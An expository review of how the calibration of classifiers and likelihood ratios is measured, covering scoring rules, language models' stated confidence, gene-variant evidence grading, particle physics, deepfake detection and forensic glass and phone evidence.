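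Ferrer and Ramos argue that testers should judge a classifier's probabilities by the average of a proper scoring rule, because it measures the loss from the decisions people would make with those probabilities. They object to judging classifiers by any calibration measure, however well a tester estimates it, and think developers should use such measures only to decide whether recalibration is worthwhile.

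For that purpose they propose the calibration loss, which is the score before recalibration minus the score after it. The recalibration model must come from held-out data or cross-validation, so that overfitting does not exaggerate the loss. The loss directly measures how much a developer would gain by recalibrating, and a negative value means that recalibration made the score worse.

The invented classifier shows why they distrust the expected calibration error. Its logarithmic score is 0.601, whereas stating 0.75, its overall accuracy, for every photograph would give a better score of 0.562. An average gap of nine points is therefore enough to make its confidences score worse than a constant that carries no information about individual photographs. The straight-line recalibration improves the score to 0.538, but this figure is optimistic because the line is fitted to the same data.

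Their experiments with real classifiers include even larger discrepancies. In this table, a logarithmic score of 1 is what a system would get by always stating the class frequencies:

| Task and system | Expected calibration error | Score before recalibration | Score after | Share of score lost to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian voices, speaker comparison | 8.6% | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% |
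| "Speakers in the Wild", speaker comparison | 0.2% | 0.189 | 0.158 | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet | 3.9% | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, RepVGG | 3.2% | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, RepVGG | 5.6% | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% |

The first voice system could separate speakers almost perfectly, but its stated probabilities scored nearly twice as badly as always stating the class frequencies. Its expected calibration error of 8.6% does not show how poor they were, and the top-class version of that error was only 1.8%. The second voice system had a negligible error of 0.2%, yet miscalibration still accounted for a sixth of its score. The system in the last row had a noticeable error but almost nothing to gain from recalibration, at least of the kind tested.

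The two CIFAR-10 systems support the broader claim. Before recalibration, the RepVGG network was miscalibrated, yet it scored 0.092, better than the recalibrated ResNet's 0.101. Anyone who had to use one of these two systems without further changes should have chosen the RepVGG network.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, argues for testing calibration separately in large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It gives two reasons. Millions of people ask these models about subjects they cannot check, so a model's confidence is their only sign of whether to believe an answer, and two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. But a proper score would also distinguish two such models, so the argument shows that researchers should test confidence as well as accuracy, but not that they should test calibration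 by itself.

Forensic work provides a better reason to report calibration. A juror cannot change a laboratory's software, but if she learns that its LRs of 10,000 are worth about 100, she can correct the number herself. Ferrer and Ramos say that a calibration figure has no practical role if nobody can change the system, but the juror can use one. An average score would not let her make this correction, since even the nearly perfect system that returned 10,000 far too often had an excellent Cllr. Ferrer and Ramos would reply that the scoring rule should suit the application, but a laboratory does not know the juror's prior odds. Their argument is convincing for choosing between classifiers but much weaker for interpreting a single reported value.

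### Where the LR metrics fit

Machine-learning researchers call the average logarithmic score cross-entropy, and Cllr is a cross-entropy that weights H1 and H2 equally. The other LR metrics also have near relatives:

| LR metric | Nearest relative for stated probabilities | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cllr-cal | Calibration loss | Refits with PAV on the test data instead of using held-out data |
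| devPAV | Expected calibration error | Measures gaps in log LRs, and averages over the range of LRs instead of over predictions |
| Calibration discrepancy | The gap in one bin | Uses a log scale and comes with confidence bounds |
| Empirical cross-entropy plot | Cross-entropy | Repeats the calculation for every prior |

Ferrer and Ramos present their calibration loss as a generalisation of Brümmer and du Preez's method. They also insist on held-out data, which would address much of Morrison's objection to Cllr-cal but would require more comparisons or cross-validation.

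The log scale is the most important difference for evidence, because an LR that is 100 times too large may change the probability by only one percentage point. The probability scale is reasonable for researchers who test classifiers, because they mostly care about predictions that are right 60% or 95% of the time.

### Language models that state their own confidence

A language model can state a probability in words along with its answer. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these probabilities are too high on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

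Open mathematical problems are about as hard as tasks get. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They later removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the list stated them badly. In about three weeks of work the model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer:

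| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.513. The usual weaknesses of this measure have little effect here. With so few problems, a perfectly calibrated model would score only about 0.08 by chance. The model is overconfident in all five bins, so merging bins would not cancel any errors or change the result. Each problem has only two outcomes, so the measure does not neglect any class. The top bin contains a single problem and contributes only 0.01 to the error.

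The model kept only the problems to which it gave a probability of at least 50%, but this selection does not explain its miscalibration either, because a calibrated forecaster is also calibrated on its forecasts of at least 50%. A more serious limitation is that some problems were linked. One argument settled two of them and another settled three, so the nine successes amount to fewer than nine independent results.

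The stated probabilities still helped distinguish solved problems from unsolved ones. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. Three of the nine solved problems and five of the 78 unsolved ones had stated probabilities in the 0.80s, so a forecast in that range has an LR of about 5 in favour of success. Recalibration could make such forecasts useful, though eight problems are too few to estimate the LR precisely.

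ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a proper score in *ConfidenceBench*, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some require spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models, which newer ones have since replaced, answered every question three times and stated a probability of being right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

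The Brier score uses no bins, so it avoids the faults of binning. The study treats it as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 0.827 every time. The human tester answered 70.5% correctly and could have scored 0.208 by stating 0.705 every time. Their actual scores were almost equal, so the person gained far more from knowing which answers to doubt.

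Expected calibration error would not have shown this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the error is zero for any model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence.

The study's baseline is also misleading as a test of calibration. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A model that always states 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would also do worse than the baseline, at 0.25. No calibrated set of probabilities can have an expected Brier score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is strong evidence of miscalibration, which accounts for at least about 0.117 of its score.

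## Classifiers that report likelihood ratios: gene variants, particle physics and deepfakes

A classifier's probability depends on the evidence and on how common each class was in its training data. Removing the effect of the class frequencies leaves a likelihood ratio. Geneticists, particle physicists and forensic scientists all obtain likelihood ratios from classifiers in this way, but they check the ratios very differently.

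### Dividing out the base rate

Suppose a classifier has learned from n₁ examples of H1 and n₂ examples of H2, and its probabilities are calibrated for that mixture. By Bayes' rule, its odds for H1 are the LR times n₁/n₂, so

LR = (p / (1 − p)) / (n₁ / n₂),

where p is the stated probability of H1. With balanced training data, a probability of 0.9 gives an LR of 9. If the training data had nine examples of H2 for every one of H1, a probability of 0.9 would give an LR of 81, because it would take stronger evidence to reach the same probability.

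If H1 is rare, it can remain improbable even with an LR of 9. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, the posterior odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The classifier was calibrated on balanced data, so its output probability of 0.9 is about 100 times too high here. The LR of 9 still applies, because dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds removes the effect of the prior.

The division does not correct a miscalibrated classifier. If H1 is true in only 70% of the balanced cases with an output of 0.9, the LR should be 2.3.

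The LR does not carry over if the evidence changes, as when a voice system is used on speakers who all share an accent. Suppose 9% of hospital patients with pneumonia and 1% of those without it have X-rays that get an output of 0.9. In a walk-in clinic, where the disease is usually milder, perhaps only 3% of pneumonia patients get this output. If the rate among the other patients is still 1%, the LR falls from 9 to 3. New base rates often come with changes like this, because a place where the disease is rarer tends to have different patients.

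A hypothesis that covers several possibilities causes a similar problem. Suppose certain phone data are produced by 50% of people who are running, 20% of those who are cycling and 1% of those who are sitting. If H2 is "cycling or sitting", and cycling and sitting are equally likely, the LR for running is 0.50/0.105, or about 5. If sitting accounts for 90% of H2 instead, the LR is about 17. The LR therefore depends on the base rates within H2, though not on the base rate of H2 as a whole.

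### Grading gene variants

A missense variant is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid in the resulting protein. Some are pathogenic (disease-causing) and others are benign (harmless), but laboratories often cannot tell which. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' classifications, are uncertain.

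Under American guidelines from 2015, laboratories combine several kinds of evidence, each graded as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Computer predictions could count only as supporting. Tavtigian and colleagues later assigned each grade an LR that is the square of the LR for the grade below, so two pieces of supporting evidence equal one moderate piece, and two moderate pieces equal one strong piece.

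Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, used this scheme to grade the scores of 13 prediction programs. They estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. They then set the LR for "very strong" at 1,124, so that the combinations of evidence that the guidelines call "pathogenic" would generally give a posterior probability of at least 99%. The other thresholds follow by taking square roots. Some laboratories assume a prior of 10% and start from 350 instead:

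| Grade | Points | Minimum LR, prior 4.41% | Minimum LR, prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.406 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.790 | 4.33 |
| Strong | 4 | 33.53 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 350 |

The thresholds for evidence that a variant is benign are the reciprocals, so an LR of 1/33.53 or less is strong. The points are logarithms of the LR, and in the first version each point multiplies the odds by 2.4. The grade depends on the prior, although the LR does not, so an LR of 25 is moderate evidence in the first version and strong evidence in the second. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* uses the second version for a newer predictor.

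### Estimating the LR of a single score

Pejaver and colleagues calculated the LR of each score using only variants with nearly the same score. They used 11,834 variants that ClinVar listed in 2019 as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, likely benign or benign. Around each score they took the narrowest window that held at least 100 of these variants and at least 3% of the rare variants in gnomAD, a large collection of genomes from the general population. The LR is the share of all pathogenic variants that fall in the window, divided by the share of all benign variants that do.

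For example, suppose the data contain 4,000 pathogenic and 8,000 benign variants, and a score window contains 60 of the pathogenic variants and 40 of the benign ones. The LR is (60/4,000)/(40/8,000) = 3. Although 60% of the variants in the window are pathogenic, a new variant with a score in this window has only a 12% chance of being pathogenic, given the prior of 4.41%.

Pejaver and colleagues counted a score as supporting evidence only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its LR reached the threshold. They estimated this bound by resampling the data 10,000 times. In the example, the LR is 3 but the bound is about 2.1, which is below the threshold, so the score counts as no evidence. Each grade begins at the lowest score above which the bound never falls below that grade's threshold.

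They rejected the simpler method of calculating one LR for all variants above a cut-off. That LR is an average that includes variants with much higher scores, so it would overstate the evidence for a variant just above the cut-off.

Four of the 13 programs provided strong evidence for pathogenicity, and none provided very strong evidence. One of the four, REVEL, combines the outputs of other predictors into a score between 0 and 1. A score counts as supporting evidence from 0.644, moderate from 0.773 and strong from 0.932.

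The cut-offs that developers recommend can be badly misleading by this standard. For the program CADD, a common cut-off for harmful variants is 20, but a score of 20 has an LR of about 0.16, which is evidence that the variant is benign. About 65% of the rare gnomAD variants score above that cut-off.

Pejaver and colleagues tested their grades on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar after 2019. For each program and grade, they calculated the LR of a score in that grade's range. All the strong ranges exceeded the required 33.53. Only the moderate range of a program called PhyloP fell short of the threshold for its grade, and only slightly.

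Some geneticists still worried that the new grades would produce too much strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked this in the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. The median person had one variant with strong evidence of pathogenicity, and nobody had more than four.

Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied the same method to newer predictors. AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY all reached strong evidence for pathogenicity, but were at best modestly better than the earlier four. AlphaMissense's developers recommend a cut-off of 0.564, but in this calibration supporting evidence starts at 0.792 and strong evidence at 0.990. No variant in the later test set reached ESM1b's threshold for strong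 evidence, so that threshold remains untested. Bergquist and colleagues also tried the predictor EVE but did not recommend its thresholds, because it had no scores for about half of the benign variants.

Even a correct LR can mislead if a laboratory counts the same evidence twice. Predictors give high scores to changes in critical parts of a protein, and the guidelines award separate points for a variant's position in such a part. Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit the combined evidence from these two sources to four points, the level the guidelines call strong. They also tell laboratories to choose a predictor before seeing its scores, since picking the most extreme of several scores would overstate the evidence.

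### Variants the predictor has already seen

Most predictors were trained on databases like those used to test them. A predictor may give a variant an extreme score because it was trained on that variant's classification, and the LR estimated from such variants will be too large for new ones. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* distinguishes this variant-level circularity from gene-level circularity, in which the test variants are new but come from genes in the training data. If nearly all the known variants in a gene are pathogenic, a predictor can do well by giving every variant in that gene a high score.

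*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* examined the effect of variant-level circularity by testing seven programs with and without their training variants. All seven looked notably better when those variants were included, and their ranking changed.

Pejaver and colleagues removed the known training variants of the programs they graded. For programs that combine other predictors' scores, they also removed those predictors' training variants where they could. But they kept other variants from the same genes, so gene-level circularity may remain.

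Another kind of circularity comes from the labels. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* warns that existing predictors may already have influenced ClinVar's classifications. If a laboratory called a variant pathogenic partly because of its REVEL score, that variant will later seem to confirm REVEL. Giving a predictor's scores more official weight makes it harder to test that weight on new classifications. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* notes that the problem may grow now that predictions can count as more than supporting evidence.

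Chen and colleagues avoided this circularity for some variants by using only those whose classification did not need a prediction. They could identify these variants because expert panels in a programme called ClinGen record every piece of evidence behind their classifications. In 16 genes with at least ten such variants, the evidence from REVEL was in the right direction for 83% to 100% of them. This tests the direction of the evidence but not the size of the LR.

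### One LR for every gene?

Pejaver and colleagues pooled variants from all disease genes, but the proportion of variants that are pathogenic differs between genes. Chen and colleagues estimated this proportion for each of 648 genes, and their estimates ranged from nearly 0% to 32.2%. This difference would not by itself change the LR, but it does change the posterior probability. An LR of 33.53 gives a posterior probability of 25% in a gene with a prior of 1%, and 94% in a gene with a prior of 32.2%.

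The scores are also distributed differently from gene to gene, and this does change the LR. In MSH2, a gene linked to cancer, several ranges of REVEL scores that counted as evidence of pathogenicity contained no excess of pathogenic variants. The pooled thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for only 53% of the gene's classified variants, compared with 93% for thresholds fitted to MSH2 alone. The 93% is probably an overestimate, because those thresholds were set partly using MSH2's own variants.

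Most genes have too few classified variants for gene-specific thresholds. Chen and colleagues simulated genes with known LRs and measured miscalibration in evidence points, accepting an average error of up to one point. Simple recalibration curves worked best with few variants, and flexible ones with more. Only 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease, had enough data. For the rest, they pooled parts of proteins that had similar score distributions. This pooling did about as well as the original thresholds when they checked it on 14 genes against the ClinGen classifications that did not rely on predictions.

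The software in Badonyi's *An R package for variant effect calibration to ACMG/AMP evidence levels* will calibrate a gene with as few as ten pathogenic and ten benign variants. A sample this small cannot by itself justify a high grade of evidence. Even if all the pathogenic variants score above some value and none of the benign ones do, the true share of benign variants above that value could still be about 26%, which supports an LR of only about 4. Any larger LR depends on the smooth curves the software draws through the scores.

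### Particle physics: comparing the LR with the right answer

Physicists often need the LR between two theories for what a detector recorded. Their simulators can generate collisions under either theory but usually cannot calculate how probable a particular collision is under each. A classifier can supply the ratio without calculating either probability.

The physicist simulates equal numbers of collisions under the two theories, H1 and H2, and trains a neural network to tell them apart, using a proper scoring rule as the penalty. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities of a collision x under H1 and H2. Among simulated collisions like x, the proportion from H1 is p₁(x)/(p₁(x) + p₂(x)). The average penalty is lowest when the network outputs this proportion, and the corresponding odds are p₁(x)/p₂(x), the LR. Physicists call this the "likelihood ratio trick".

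Some penalties make the network output the LR directly. One of them has an expected value at x of

−p₁ ln f − p₂(1 − f),

where f is the output. Its slope is −p₁/f + p₂, which is zero when f = p₁/p₂.

In *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (2023), Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman measured how close such networks come to the true LR. In their simplest test, x is a single number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.1 under H1 or −0.1 under H2, so the true LR is e^(0.2x). They trained 100 networks for each of four penalties on a million simulated values, then calculated the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true LRs on 100,000 new values.

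Networks trained with the logarithmic or Brier score had an error of about 0.008. Two networks trained with other penalties to output the LR directly had errors of 0.015 and 0.025. These two networks used a widely used output function that replaces negative values with zero. With an exponential output instead, which amounts to learning the log LR, their errors also fell to about 0.008, so the form of the output mattered more than the penalty.

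A system that always returned 1 would be perfectly calibrated here but have an error of about 0.16, some 20 times that of the best networks. Comparison with the true LR is a stricter test than calibration because it also penalises a system for ignoring information. But nearly all values of x lie between −3 and 3, where the true LR is between 0.55 and 1.8, so the test shows little about LRs in the thousands. Absolute error would also be a poor measure over a wider range, since a difference of 0.01 is negligible for an LR of 1 but very large for an LR of 0.001.

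Even in this simple problem, classifiers trained with the two direct penalties and the original output function quickly became inaccurate outside the range that the training data covered well. Those trained with the logarithmic and Brier scores stayed within 3% of the true LR beyond x = 4. For realistic simulated collisions, no formula gives the true LR. Rizvi and colleagues approximated it with a normalizing flow, a neural network that models the probabilities themselves, so they were comparing the classifiers with another fitted model.

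### Deepfakes

A deepfake detector gives each image a score for how likely it is to be fake. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* turns this score into an LR for "fake" against "real". The researchers fitted one smooth curve to the scores of known fake images and another to the scores of known real images. They then divided the height of the fake curve at the image's score by the height of the real curve at the same score. Because they modelled each class separately, they did not need to divide out a base rate.

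They tested the system on frames from videos not used to build it. Of the fake images, 6.9% had LRs below 1, and 9.2% of the real ones had LRs above 1. The paper describes these LRs as capped between 1/1,000 and 1,000 (−3 and 3 on the log10 scale), but the limits they calculated from the data are tighter, about 1/230 and 98.

The system's LRs had a Cllr of 0.290. Refitting them to the test images with PAV gave a Cllr-min of 0.163, although the paper's abstract describes this as the Cllr after calibration. Miscalibration accounted for 0.127, or 44%, of the system's Cllr. PAV may have overfitted more than the number of images suggests, because the 3,291 real frames came from only 103 videos.

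All these images came from one collection, FaceForensics++. The detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.983 on that collection to between 0.621 and 0.783 on five sets of images from elsewhere. The researchers did not report calibration for the new sets, but such weak discrimination limits how large the LRs should be. A calibrated Gaussian system with an area of 0.621 would give an LR above 5 to fewer than one fake in 1,000. If the detector still returns LRs near its cap on such images, it greatly overstates the evidence.

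### Phone traces

*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* estimates LRs for what someone was doing while carrying a phone, such as running rather than riding a tram. Volunteers carried four iPhones while performing 19 activities, and the phones stored step counts and similar data. For each of the 171 pairs of activities, the researchers trained a CatBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees. They recalibrated its scores by logistic regression and divided the resulting odds by the class odds of the training data to get the LRs. They then tested the LRs on people who were not in the training data.

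Cllr was below 1 for 167 of the pairs. The worst pair was train and tram, with a Cllr of 1.02 and a Cllr-min of 0.94. The system for that pair was fairly well calibrated but could hardly distinguish the two activities.

The most accurate classifiers did not give the best LRs:

| Classifier | Correct classifications | Mean Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.6% | 0.609 |
| XGBoost | 86.2% | 0.760 |
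| CatBoost | 85.0% | 0.504 |
| Single decision tree | 83.3% | 1.305 |

The researchers conclude that a weaker classifier with better calibration can make a better LR system. Their recalibration method may also have contributed to this result, because they fitted the logistic regression to the classifier's scores on its own training data. A classifier that has partly memorised its training data separates those examples too well, so the regression gives its scores too much weight. The more accurate classifiers might have done better with separate data for recalibration.

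The study also tested how well the LRs carry over to a phone model absent from the training data, by leaving out one model and testing on that model alone. Cllr rose by 0.04 on average, and by 0.19 for the worst-affected pair. Where people carried the phone, such as in a pocket or a backpack, made no significant difference.

### Glass: training a network to produce good LRs

The deepfake and phone systems reduce all the evidence to a score, while a feature-based system models the measurements themselves. For two glass fragments, the numerator of its LR reflects how similar they are, and the denominator reflects how typical the crime-scene fragment is of glass in general. The standard model has two levels, one for variation within a pane and one for variation between panes. It assumes normal distributions, but measurements of real glass don't follow them closely, so its LRs are usually poorly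 calibrated.

*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* keeps this model but trains its parameters like those of a neural network, choosing the values that give the lowest Cllr instead of those that make the measurements most probable. The data were measurements of 18 elements in 1,053 panes of glass. The best version also lets the amount of variation within a pane differ between panes, and averages over the uncertainty about that amount. This mainly corrected LRs that had been far too small for same-source pairs.

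The study split the panes at random into training, validation and test sets 21 times. The mean Cllr on the test sets was 0.034, compared with 0.15 for the best earlier feature-based system on similar German data. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's existing system, which recalibrates the output of the two-level model, did better, with a mean of 0.022.

The averages hide errors in the largest LRs. In the run with median performance on the validation data, the system gave very large LRs to a few different-source pairs, and at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower it did worse than a system that always reports an LR of 1. In the best run, the most extreme LRs were still about ten times too strong.

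Feature-based LRs are attractive mainly because they can be explained as similarity divided by typicality. Training for a low Cllr partly undermines this explanation. Some of the fitted model's variances were far larger than those in the data, and some of its 18 components mainly shifted the LRs up or down instead of comparing the fragments. These adjustments improved the LRs overall, but they make it harder to interpret the numerator and denominator as probabilities of the measurements.

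### What each field accepts as proof

Geneticists test whether the evidence is at least as strong as its grade. If the variants that a program grades as moderate have an LR of 30, the program passes, even though 30 is five times the minimum for that grade. By the definition of calibration, the grade understates the evidence. Using the lower confidence bound makes the test even more cautious. "Calibrated" in this field is therefore closer to "not overstated", which makes sense if overstating the evidence is the worse mistake.

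Physicists can compare each LR with the correct value only in problems simple enough to have a formula. Their simulators allow another check, based on the way physicists already use LRs to reweight simulated data. If the LRs are correct, collisions simulated under H2 and weighted by their LRs should look like collisions simulated under H1. A calibrated system passes this check when physicists compare only the distribution of the LRs, but if it has ignored useful information, it may fail when they compare the particles' energies or directions. Forensic laboratories cannot do this on the same scale, because they cannot simulate unlimited samples of glass or voices.

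Forensic researchers mostly rely on Cllr, its split into discrimination and calibration, and plots of the refitted LRs. Unlike the geneticists' test, these methods count both overstatement and understatement as errors. But the glass system had an excellent Cllr despite its errors at high LRs. Checking each range of LRs separately, as the geneticists do, would probably have revealed those errors if enough different-source pairs had fallen in the high ranges.
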